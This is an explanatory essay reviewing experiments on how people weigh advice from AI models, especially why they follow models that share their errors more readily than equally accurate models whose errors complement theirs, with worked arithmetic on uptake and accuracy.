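# Why people over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that would correct them

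## How people take advice from models, and when two sets of errors overlap

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Doctors read scans beside a program's verdict, judges receive risk scores for defendants, and anyone who asks a chatbot which job to apply for is in much the same position, less formally. An everyday case shows how the arrangement can go wrong. Someone invites speakers to a panel and ends up with a list of men. The organiser sees no gender bias in the list, because gender never came to mind while the invitations went out. A member of the audience, who sees only the result, is likelier to suspect bias. The behavioural researcher Carey Morewedge gives this example in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

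Suppose the organiser asks two programs for more names. One returns more men, several of whom the organiser already had in mind. The other returns many women the organiser had never considered. To the organiser, the first list looks competent and the second looks slightly off.

People who do not know their own biases cannot tell a model that repeats those biases from a model that is right. If so, we would expect them to follow a similar model (one whose errors largely overlap with their own) too readily, and to reject corrections from a complementary model, which tends to be right where they are wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on AI advisers in *Advice from artificial intelligence* and found that people use advice more when they perceive the adviser as similar to themselves, but also when the adviser has expertise they lack. These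 findings are compatible, because people can recognize that they lack a skill while remaining unaware of a bias. Someone who cannot read an X-ray knows that they cannot, and so has an obvious reason to defer to a program that can.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) makes a judgement alone, sees advice from another person or a model, and then makes a final judgement. In a typical one, reported in *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti et al., 2015), 178 online participants guessed the weights of 30 household objects, such as a trash can or a doll's house, from each object's picture and dimensions. After each guess, they saw what was presented as another participant's guess (actually the average of two people's guesses from a pilot) and could revise their own.

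Where the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 4 kg, sees advice of 6 kg and settles on 4.6 kg, the weight is 0.6/2, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

People typically move less than halfway from their own opinion toward an adviser's. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that his respondents tended to weight their own opinion above the adviser's, which researchers call egocentric discounting. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites two estimates of the weight people give to advice, 0.2 to 0.3 from a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal and an average of 0.39 from a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues.

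*Context of advice* points out that giving advice a weight of 0.5 is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate. In that case, if the two estimates are also independent, their average usually beats either one alone. Expert advice deserves more than half, but when Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants the output of a random number generator as advice, any weight at all was too much. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting on broader grounds, arguing that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they listened more, but that too much trust can seriously harm them outside it. That seems plausible, though it is hard to test. Either way, egocentric discounting reduces the influence of advice in general, so it can explain why people under-use a good model but not, by itself, why they would follow one model more than another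 that is equally accurate.

Many experiments with models use yes-or-no questions, so people can't average their answer with the model's and must either keep their first answer or switch. The useful measure here is the uptake rate, the share of opposing advice after which the person switches to the model's answer. Advice is "opposing" when it differs from the person's first judgement. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) call this rate conditional influence in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, a study of 901 participants that supplied much of the direct evidence on error overlap.

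Researchers can't tell from an uptake rate alone whether people were wise to switch to a model's answer; they also need to know whose answer was right. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are easy to spot after a disagreement, when over-reliance means switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the model's is right.

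When a person's first judgement matches the model's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or would have kept the answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which ten used this approach and ten used an older one. The older approach counts a person as over-relying if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the model and keep it.

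Neither way of counting over-reliance works well for a model that shares its user's errors. The older one attributes to the model mistakes that the person would have made alone. The newer one leaves out false confirmation, in which the model agrees with a wrong judgement, and a similar model produces many such cases. A study that reports low over-reliance on a similar model may have included few disagreements.

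Raees and Papangelis also give reasons to be careful with this literature as a whole. Twenty of their 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated model. Most work on these measures concerns questions with a fixed right answer, but many conversations with chatbots don't involve such questions.

### What people know about their own errors

To take good corrections and refuse bad ones, a person needs some sense of when their own first judgement is weak. Part of this is calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right about eight times in ten when they feel 80% sure. (Some papers, including the one by von Felten and colleagues, also use "calibration" for something else, namely how well a person's reliance tracks the correctness of the model's advice.)

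People see biases in others more readily than in themselves, which is called the bias blind spot. It concerns people's tendencies, whereas calibration concerns single answers. The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and persists in high-stakes fields, including investing, medicine, human resources and law.

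Scopelliti et al. measured the bias blind spot with short descriptions of 14 biases, such as judging attractive people too kindly, or taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. Participants rated how prone they were to each bias, and how prone the average American was. Of 661 respondents, 85.2% showed the blind spot by a fairly lenient statistical test, and one showed the reverse. The size of a person's blind spot had no detectable relation to six tests of decision-making skill, one of which measured over- and underconfidence. Only 100 people took those tests, so the study could have missed a weak relation. Still, people who think they are unusually free of bias do not seem to make better decisions.

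In the experiment with household objects, participants with a larger blind spot also gave the other person's guess less weight. The effect was modest, at most about 0.05 of weight per unit of blind-spot score. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, such people also learned less from training meant to reduce bias. The adviser in the experiment was human, and the researchers did not vary whether the adviser shared the participant's errors. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that a blind spot makes people listen less in general, and doesn't show whether it also makes them prefer an adviser with the same faults.

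*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports direct evidence against the thesis. Participants saw more of their own biases in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in decisions attributed to themselves, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this held even when participants could earn a cash bonus if their ratings of bias matched another participant's. They were more likely to see racial bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, but equally likely to see the influence of a defensible feature such as star ratings, so they were not simply harsher on algorithms overall.

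The explanation is the same as for the speaker panel. People judge their own decisions partly by what they remember thinking, and they don't remember any prejudice. They can judge an algorithm, like a stranger, only by the outcome.

So a model that repeats a person's bias can help that person see it. The participants in those experiments were looking for bias because the researchers had asked them to rate it. A person who takes advice one case at a time gets no such prompt and seldom looks at the model's answers as a set, so each answer that matches their own looks right. This difference probably explains why people still over-rely on models that share their biases. If this conjecture is correct, that over-reliance should shrink when people review many of a model's decisions together.

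### Four things a model can share with its user

Saying that a model "shares its user's errors" can mean several things, and an experiment on one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

A model and a person can make errors on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. Both may misidentify a blurred photograph, for example, without sharing a tendency that caused the error. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used this kind of overlap to build their human-like aids, which erred on the questions that most people got wrong, whatever the reason.

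A directional bias is different because the errors tend to go one way. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten non-specific symptoms. People are prone to base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is, so they tend to diagnose dengue, the rare disease, too often. One version of the model advising them was trained on data with too many dengue cases, so it also predicted dengue too often. The researchers found that the two biases reinforced each other, while a model with balanced training data helped participants improve their reliance over time. The sample was small and the patients were synthetic, so the study is weak evidence for the size of the effect. It still illustrates that a person and a model can share a bias for different reasons, in this case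 a habit of thought and an unbalanced dataset.

A model and its user can also share miscalibrated confidence. If a program reports 95% certainty in just those cases where its user feels certain and is wrong, the user loses one of the few warnings available, an adviser's hesitation. The model and user can both be overconfident without making many of the same errors, since they may be overconfident about different things.

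Finally, a model can share its user's values. Two people may agree on every fact about a proposed motorway and disagree about whether to build it, because one cares more about travel times and the other about the woodland. Neither has made an error, so if a model gives the answer one of them favours, over-reliance and under-reliance have no clear meaning. A finding that people prefer a chatbot with their own politics therefore does not show that they prefer one with their own mistakes. People may well assume that a model that shares their priorities is better informed, but an experimenter would have to test that separately.

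### One hundred cases

In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Two models each get 80 right. One, the similar model, is wrong only on questions the person also gets wrong, while the other, the complementary model, is wrong only on questions the person gets right.

| Out of 100 cases | Similar model | Complementary model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right, model right | 70 | 50 |
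| Person right, model wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Person wrong, model right | 10 | 30 |
| Person wrong, model wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Disagreements | 10 | 50 |
| Best possible team score | 80 | 100 |
| Worst possible team score | 70 | 50 |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give the same bounds in general form. People score highest if they accept all correct advice that contradicts their first answer and reject all incorrect advice that does so, and lowest if they do the opposite. Both bounds assume that people keep their first answer whenever the model agrees with it. This is a safe simplification because only about 1% of decisions in their experiments involved a participant dropping an answer that the machine had just confirmed.

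Given these bounds, the team can gain or lose far more with the complementary model than with the similar one. With the similar model, the team cannot score above 80. It also cannot score below the person's own 70, because the model never contradicts a right answer.

Where the team lands in between depends on uptake. Let r be the uptake rate for the similar model's opposing advice, all of which is right. Each switch turns a wrong answer into a right one, so:

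team score with the similar model = 70 + 10r

The complementary model gives both kinds of opposing advice. Let c be the uptake rate for its 30 correct contradictions and w the uptake rate for its 20 wrong ones. The person gains on the former and loses on the latter:

team score with the complementary model = 70 + 30c − 20w

Suppose the person cannot tell good opposing advice from bad, so that c = w = r. Then the second formula becomes 70 + 30r − 20r, which is 70 + 10r, the same as the first. The complementary model's extra corrections and extra misdirections cancel, leaving only the 10-point gap in accuracy.

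This holds for any choice of numbers. The number of cases where only the model is right, minus the number where only the person is right, always equals the model's score minus the person's, because the cases where both are right count towards both scores and cancel out. With indiscriminate uptake, the gain is therefore the uptake rate times the difference in accuracy, regardless of how much the errors overlap. Even total deference (r = 1) brings the team to 80 with either model, and the person then contributes nothing.

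Complementary errors are an advantage only when c exceeds w. With c = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the team scores 84, which beats both the person and the model alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. If c and w are both 0.3, the team scores 73. If the same person trusts the similar model more and follows it 60% of the time, that team scores 76, so the similar model is the better aid in practice. If the person is more easily led astray than corrected, with c = 0.2 and w = 0.4, the score drops to 68, below the person's score without advice.

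For c to rise above w, people's confidence has to be lower on the answers they get wrong than on the ones they get right. Calibration alone is not enough. Someone who gets 70 of 100 questions right and claims to be 70% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to give up. Suppose instead that the person feels unsure on 40 questions, including 25 of their 30 errors but only 4 of the complementary model's 20. If they switch to the model's answer only when unsure, they gain 25 answers and lose 4, for a score of 91. If their doubts fall at random, so that they feel unsure on 40% of the cases in every row of the table, the same rule gains 12 answers and loses 8, for a score of 74.

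The kind of error a person makes affects whether they accept a correction. Hard cases often feel hard, so a person who gets one wrong has some chance of welcoming the correction. A judgement that comes from an unseen bias tends to feel like any other, so opposing advice looks like the model's mistake.

Someone who never learns the right answers can judge the two models only against their own answers. By that measure, the similar model in the table appears to be right 90 times out of 100 and the complementary model 50 times, although each is actually right 80 times. Of the 90 agreements with the similar model, 20 confirm a wrong answer, while none of the 50 agreements with the complementary model do. A person who treats each agreement as independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect, will become more confident in those 20 wrong answers.

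## Two equally accurate aids, one with human-like errors and one without

The person in the 100-case example never saw the right answers, so they could judge the two models only by how often each agreed with them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants how accurate the aid was and, for the first half of the experiment, showed them the right answer after every case. Participants still accepted opposing advice more readily from an aid that made human-like errors than from an equally accurate aid that did not.

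### Eighteen aids, made by flipping right answers

Each participant worked on one of three tasks. Some looked at a photograph of a face and judged whether the person was over or under 21. Others read a real defendant's age, sex and criminal record and predicted whether that person would commit a new crime within two years. The rest read a summary of a speed date and predicted whether one of the daters wanted to see the other again.

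To find out where people go wrong, the researchers first had 305 people, about 100 per task, answer all 50 cases in their task without help. They were right 72% of the time on the age task and 59% of the time on each of the other two, reoffending and speed dates. Accuracy varied widely between cases, with nearly everyone right on some and most people wrong on others.

The researchers made the aids by taking the true answers and flipping some of them. They flipped the answers to the cases people most often got wrong for the human-like aid, the cases people most often got right for the anti-human-like aid, and randomly chosen cases for the random aid. Each type came in two versions, one as accurate as the first group's majority vote (76% for age, 64% for speed dates and 60% for reoffending) and one that was 84% accurate in every task, making 18 aids across the three tasks. Because none of the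 aids was a trained model, the researchers could change which cases an aid got wrong without changing its accuracy.

The paper gives an example with two defendants. One was a 27-year-old man with a domestic violence misdemeanour and three prior crimes, and the other was a 34-year-old woman with a felony for cocaine possession and twelve prior crimes. Most of the first group expected both to reoffend (89% for the man, 94% for the woman), but only the woman did. The human-like aid predicted that both would, so it shared the majority's mistake about the man. The anti-human-like aid predicted that neither would, so it was right about the man and wrong about the woman. Each aid got one case right, but most people would have thought the anti-human-like aid was wrong about both.

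Another 596 people then used one aid each, answering every case before and after seeing its advice. For the first 25 cases, they learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right, which let them judge the aid's strengths. They got no feedback on the next 25, but they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. After each set of 25, they estimated the aid's accuracy and rated how useful and predictable it was. The researchers told them the actual scores only afterwards.

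### People underrated the anti-human-like aid

Participants rated the human-like aid higher than the anti-human-like one on all three measures. The gap was 0.4 points for usefulness and 0.6 for predictability, both on five-point scales, and about 6 percentage points for estimated accuracy.

Comparing both aids with the random aid helps explain that gap. According to the paper's regression, participants put the human-like aid's accuracy at about 74%, the random aid's at 72% and the anti-human-like aid's at 68%. The true figure was about 75% for all three, if participants were spread evenly over the tasks and accuracy levels. So people judged the human-like aid about right and underrated the anti-human-like one. The underrating is surprising because the researchers had stated the aid's accuracy at the start and reported its exact score halfway through. Participants also rated the anti-human-like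 aid as much less useful than the random one, but did not rate the human-like aid as significantly more useful than the random one.

Participants rated the human-like aid above the random one only on predictability, and that rating was probably fair. Their first answers matched the human-like aid's advice 74% of the time, so they could predict it fairly well by assuming that it would agree with them. Their answers matched the anti-human-like aid's advice 43% of the time, so they would have predicted that aid better by assuming that it would disagree.

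### Fewer disagreements, but more switching

Participants' behaviour matters more than their ratings. Uptake was 43% for the human-like aid and 26% for the anti-human-like one. The paper prints these figures as "0.43%" and "0.26%", but its breakdown of decisions confirms that they should be 43% and 26%. The table below shows that breakdown, with uptake split by whether the advice was right.

| | Human-like | Random | Anti-human-like |
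| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing advice, per 100 decisions | 26 | 44 | 57 |
| Switches to the aid's answer, per 100 decisions | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Uptake rate | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Uptake when the advice was right (arithmetic) | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Uptake when the advice was wrong (arithmetic) | 34% | 21% | 12% |

People accepted a smaller share of the anti-human-like aid's opposing advice, but it changed more of their decisions overall because it disagreed with them more than twice as often. Anyone who counted only changed decisions would conclude that people relied more on this aid.

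Accuracy also had a large effect on uptake. In a regression that controlled for task, accuracy and phase, uptake was about 15 percentage points higher for the human-like aid than for the anti-human-like one. It was 18 points higher for aids with 84% accuracy than for those that only matched the majority vote, and about 7 points higher in the paid phase.

### Uptake of right and wrong advice

The last two rows of the table are not printed in the paper, but they follow from one of its regressions. Its baseline is wrong advice from the random aid, which people took 21% of the time. The other rates come from adding coefficients for the type of aid, for right advice and for the combination of the two:

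human-like, wrong advice: 0.210 + 0.127 = 0.337

human-like, right advice: 0.210 + 0.127 + 0.156 − 0.027 = 0.466

anti-human-like, wrong advice: 0.210 − 0.088 = 0.122

anti-human-like, right advice: 0.210 − 0.088 + 0.156 + 0.079 = 0.357

People over-relied on the human-like aid, accepting about 34% of its wrong opposing advice, compared with 12% for the anti-human-like aid. They also under-relied on the anti-human-like aid, rejecting about 64% of its corrections, compared with 53% for the human-like aid.

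The evidence that people under-rely on models that would correct them is weaker than it looks, though. People accepted correct advice from the anti-human-like aid about as often as from the random aid (36% against 37%), so its odd mistakes seem to have done little to make people reject its correct advice. The result that needs explaining is the higher acceptance rate for the human-like aid's corrections, which was 47%.

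People were also better at telling right advice from wrong when they used the anti-human-like aid. They were about 23 percentage points more likely to accept its advice when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 16 points for the random aid and 13 for the human-like one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that their results give no evidence that varying similarity helps people distinguish good advice from bad. Their regression seems to contradict this, because the coefficient for this improvement with the anti-human-like aid (0.079) is significant at the 1% level. The analysis was exploratory, so it would be good to replicate the result before relying on it.

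### What happened to accuracy

The paper reports its accuracy results as charts and significance tests. Final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti-human-like aid, a difference that was only just significant at the 5% level. On average, each disagreement with the human-like aid improved accuracy more than each disagreement with the anti-human-like aid, but this difference was also borderline. Participants with the human-like aid got significantly closer to the best score they could have reached with it than the other participants did with theirs.

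We can estimate the sizes from figures the paper does give. Averaged over the three tasks, people were right about 63% of the time before advice, and the aids about 75%. As in the 100-case example, an aid's right contradictions must outnumber its wrong ones by the difference in accuracy, which is 12 per 100 decisions. The human-like aid contradicted people 26 times per 100 decisions, so about 19 of those contradictions were right and 7 wrong. For the anti-human-like aid, about 34 were right and 22 wrong.

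| Errors per 100 decisions (arithmetic, rounded) | Human-like | Anti-human-like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before advice | 37 | 37 |
| After advice: wrong answer that the aid confirmed | 18 | 2 |
| After advice: wrong answer kept despite a correction | 10 | 22 |
| After advice: right answer dropped for wrong advice | 2 | 3 |
| After advice: total | 30 | 27 |

These estimates assume that participants were spread evenly across the 18 aids and never dropped an answer the aid had just confirmed. The estimates match all of the paper's reported results in direction.

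Accuracy rose from 63% to about 70% with the human-like aid and to about 73% with the anti-human-like one. Each aid alone was 75% accurate, so on average neither group would have beaten its aid.

The table also shows that a high rate of over-reliance needn't do much harm. People were nearly three times as likely to accept wrong opposing advice from the human-like aid, but it so rarely contradicted a right answer that it misled them about as often as the anti-human-like aid did. It did more harm by confirming wrong answers, which accounted for more than half of the errors that remained after advice. With the anti-human-like aid, most of the remaining errors came from people rejecting correct advice.

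Trusting the anti-human-like aid more would not necessarily have made people more accurate. If they had accepted its advice at the rates they gave the human-like aid, 47% when right and 34% when wrong, they would have gained between 8 and 9 points of accuracy by the same arithmetic, instead of between 9 and 10, because they would have accepted more mistakes along with more corrections. People benefited from the anti-human-like aid because they were selective. If they had accepted 26% of its opposing advice regardless of whether it was right, they would have gained only about 3 points. Accepting the human-like aid's opposing advice in the same way, at its own rate of 43%, would have gained them 5 points.

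An organisation that cannot count on people to tell right advice from wrong has a reason to choose the human-like aid. If people had accepted opposing advice only when it was wrong, they would have scored about 57% with the human-like aid and 41% with the anti-human-like one. If they had accepted it only when it was right, they would have scored 82% and 98%.

### Disagreements with the two aids were about different cases

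People followed the human-like aid's advice more often, but greater trust may explain only part of the difference. The two aids disagreed with people about different cases, and people can be easier to persuade on some cases than on others, regardless of where the advice comes from.

When the human-like aid matched the majority's accuracy, it was wrong on exactly the cases the majority got wrong, so its advice was the majority's answer. It therefore contradicted only participants who had given a minority answer. Some of these answers must have been slips or guesses, and people are easily talked out of a guess. The anti-human-like aid often contradicted answers that nearly everyone gave, and people probably felt surer of those.

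A participant who had no opinion of either aid and switched only when unsure would still switch more often after disagreeing with the human-like aid. The paper's uptake rates pool all cases. A cleaner test would compare uptake only on cases where both aids gave the same correct advice. These would be 68% of cases, because each aid is 84% accurate and they err on different cases. The ratings suggest that the aids' reputations also mattered, but it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap reputation explains.

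Distrust of the anti-human-like aid was also partly reasonable. Its mistakes fell on easy cases, where people could see for themselves that it was wrong. When an aid often fails on easy cases, it makes sense to ignore it there and listen to it on hard ones. People seldom followed its wrong advice, which fits this policy fairly well and would be odd to call a bias.

Finally, the aids resembled people in general, not the individual who used them. From the figures above, the human-like aid shared about half of its users' errors (18 of 37), while the anti-human-like aid shared about one in sixteen. A model trained on one person's past decisions could share many more of that person's mistakes, and the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat such a model. The aids also gave only predictions, with no explanation or conversation, and the online participants were younger,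 more educated and more liberal than Americans in general. No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with a current chatbot.

### Do absurd mistakes cost a model trust?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were motivated partly by a modern version of the Turing test that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in 2021. It allows a system to make mistakes that a person might make, but not ones that people would find absurd. They also drew on a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. If people are already quick to give up on algorithms, mistakes that no person would make could be especially damaging to their confidence.

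Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) give the most detailed explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. A student who fails an easy problem will probably fail hard ones too, so a teacher can learn a lot from one easy failure. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it may not hold. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. It solved 82% of them, against 67% for people recruited online, and it did no worse on the problems people found hard than on those they found easy.

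Participants expected the model to do worse on problems that people find hard, though they thought difficulty would predict its performance less strongly than another person's. When they saw the model fail, they lowered their estimate of its performance more if the problem was easy.

The same researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents rated all the answers equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food.

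Trust fell by 75% more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones. When the parents could then choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group then used it (1.3% and 3.3%). Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the unreasonable errors discouraged people from using a good source of advice.

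A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

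Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. The researchers had predicted a clear effect of difficulty and registered that prediction in advance. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI performance more than failures on hard ones. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

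Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate strange errors if the pattern is clear. For example, people trust a calculator's sums even though it can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, the tool failed only at one end of the difficulty range, so participants could see where it was weak. Dewey's users had no such pattern to learn from. This might explain why the two experiments disagree, although they also differ in many other ways. Neither experiment asked people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so neither measures how readily people accept advice that contradicts their own answer.

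These results, together with the comparison between the anti-human-like and random aids, suggest that absurd errors reliably lower people's opinion of a model but only sometimes reduce their use of it. People rated the anti-human-like aid as less useful and less accurate than the random one, but their overall uptake of its advice was not significantly lower. If its strange mistakes had made people distrust all of its advice, they should also have accepted fewer of its corrections.

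### Similar people and similar values

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also expected similarity to help because people are more receptive to human advisers who resemble them. The studies they cite include one on hotel reviews and one on matters of taste. Following a similar adviser makes sense there, since someone who likes the same hotels as you is better informed about which one you'll like. It doesn't follow that people should, or do, prefer similar advisers on questions of fact.

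Other work on human advisers found that the effect can reverse. *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* (Gino, Shang and Croson, 2009) reports three studies in which people gave more weight to a similar adviser when judging their own actions, but to a different adviser when judging someone else's. How informative the advice seemed and how difficult the judgement was helped to explain this. Sharing errors is probably a different kind of similarity from sharing personal characteristics, which would make the older literature a poor guide to how people treat a model that makes the same mistakes they do. If the two kinds worked alike, we might have expected people to favour the anti-human-like aid, because predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a stranger wants a second date, is a judgement about someone else.

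An experiment on similarity of values found nearly the same pattern. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave online workers ethical dilemmas about allocating kidneys. Some got no advice, some got recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, and some from an AI with dissimilar ones. The dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall, but when the person and the AI disagreed, people were more likely to switch if the AI's values were similar to theirs. The effect came from the values that showed in the AI's recommendations and did not depend on whether people perceived the AI as similar.

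This supports the finding about uptake but also shows that the finding does not depend on anyone making errors. Here the person and the AI differ in values, so switching to the similar AI's answer is not over-reliance.

Here too, the two AIs disagree with you about different cases. An AI that shares your values will disagree mainly about dilemmas you find close, where changing your mind is easy. One with different values will also disagree about dilemmas you feel strongly about. So you may change your answer more often when the similar AI disagrees, even if you trust both equally.

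People do not always want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an adviser's recommendation from its reasons. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who puts family first, one adviser might recommend keeping the family time because being present matters. Another might recommend the same choice because it leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. The third might recommend the promotion because the extra money would support the children.

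When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision. As in the kidney experiment, people were open to an opposing view from an adviser that shared their priorities. The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf, and they did not consistently favour any adviser for those tasks.

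Park and colleagues inferred the "opposite" decision from each person's questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured that option anyway. They also measured which adviser people would consult, not whether they would follow the advice, and someone can enjoy hearing a good argument for accepting the promotion and still decline it.

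## Choosing an adviser when nobody says who was right

Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment had accuracy figures and some right answers to go by. Outside the laboratory, people often have neither. Lu and Yin (2021) give two examples in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. A college that uses a model to help select students never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done, and an investor may wait years to learn whether a program's advice was good. People in this position still have their own opinion of each case, so they can notice how often the model agrees with them.

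A person can judge a model surprisingly well by comparing its answers with their own, even though their own may be wrong. This works if the person and the model make mistakes independently and the person knows roughly how often their own answers are right.

### What an agreement rate can reveal

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one right with probability p, while an adviser gets each one right with probability a. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong than on any others. They agree when both are right, which has probability pa, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − a). So:

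agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Solving for the adviser's accuracy gives:

a = (agreement − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Someone who is right 80% of the time and agrees with an adviser on 68% of questions can therefore work out, without an answer key, that the adviser is right (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 80% of the time.

How much a person can learn this way depends on their own accuracy. If they are right with probability p, each extra percentage point of adviser accuracy raises agreement by 2p − 1 points. That is 0.6 of a point for someone who is right 80% of the time, but only 0.2 for someone who is right 60% of the time. A person who guesses at random agrees with every independent adviser half the time and learns nothing. So the people who most need good advice are the worst at recognising it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*,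 simulated agents who learned whom to trust without feedback, and found that those with poor judgement distinguished less well between good and bad advisers.

Few people will do this algebra. They might treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy, which assumes that they themselves are always right. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that this underestimates advisers. In the example above, it would put the adviser's accuracy at 68% instead of 80%. It still ranks independent advisers correctly as long as the person does better than chance.

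### An overconfident person and two models

In this invented example, a person is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time. One model shares most of their errors. The other is more accurate, and its errors are independent of theirs.

| | Similar model | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Agreement with the person | 90% | 56% |
| Accuracy the person infers, believing p = 0.9 | 100% | 57.5% |
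| Accuracy inferred with the true p = 0.6 | impossible (250%) | 80% |

The person's mistaken inferences come from putting p = 0.9 into the formula:

similar model: (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.00

independent model: (0.56 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.575

With p = 0.6, the formula gives the right answer for the independent model, (0.56 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.80. For the similar model it gives 2.5, an impossible 250%. Even a perfect independent adviser would agree with this person only 60% of the time, because the person is wrong on the other 40%. Agreement of 90% therefore proves that the errors are not independent.

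The person overrates their own accuracy and assumes that the similar model's errors are independent of theirs. The first mistake keeps them from noticing the second, because someone who was right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect adviser 90% of the time. If they knew they were right less often than that, they would see that 90% agreement was too high for the model's errors to be independent of theirs.

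These mistakes keep the person from improving. The similar model disagrees with them on 10 questions in 100 and is right on 5 of those, so if they always follow it they still score 60. Following the independent model would raise their score to 80, but they ignore it because they think it is much less accurate than they are.

People who are told that the independent model is 80% accurate might still under-rely on it, because they overestimate their own accuracy. When a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Someone who believes they are right 90% of the time puts the probability that only they are right at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that only the model is right at 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree with the model, they therefore give it a 31% chance of being right (0.08 / 0.26) and keep their own answer. If they are actually right 60% of the time, the probabilities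 are 0.12 and 0.32, and the model's true chance of being right is 73% (0.32 / 0.44).

### Nine experiments on choosing an adviser

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments on which advisers people choose, run between 2018 and 2020 with 360 people in the final analysis. The advisers were all simple computer programs. In each experiment, participants first worked with two advisers in turn. Then, after answering each new question themselves, they chose which of the two to hear from.

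In the dots task, participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds and judged which held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. They had 60 trials with each adviser before they began choosing, and nobody told them which answers were right. In the dates task, they judged whether a twentieth-century event, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year. They were right only 59% of the time and usually had just 15 trials with each adviser. Only some of them learned the right answer after each of these trials.

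The advisers differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the participant, or in both. The table shows how often participants chose the first adviser named in each row, with the number of participants in brackets. An asterisk marks a rate that differs significantly from 50%.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* (50) | 45% (28) | 67%* (34) |
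| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61%* (50) | 63%* (35) | 52% (39) |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% (64) | 49% (29) | 83%* (31) |

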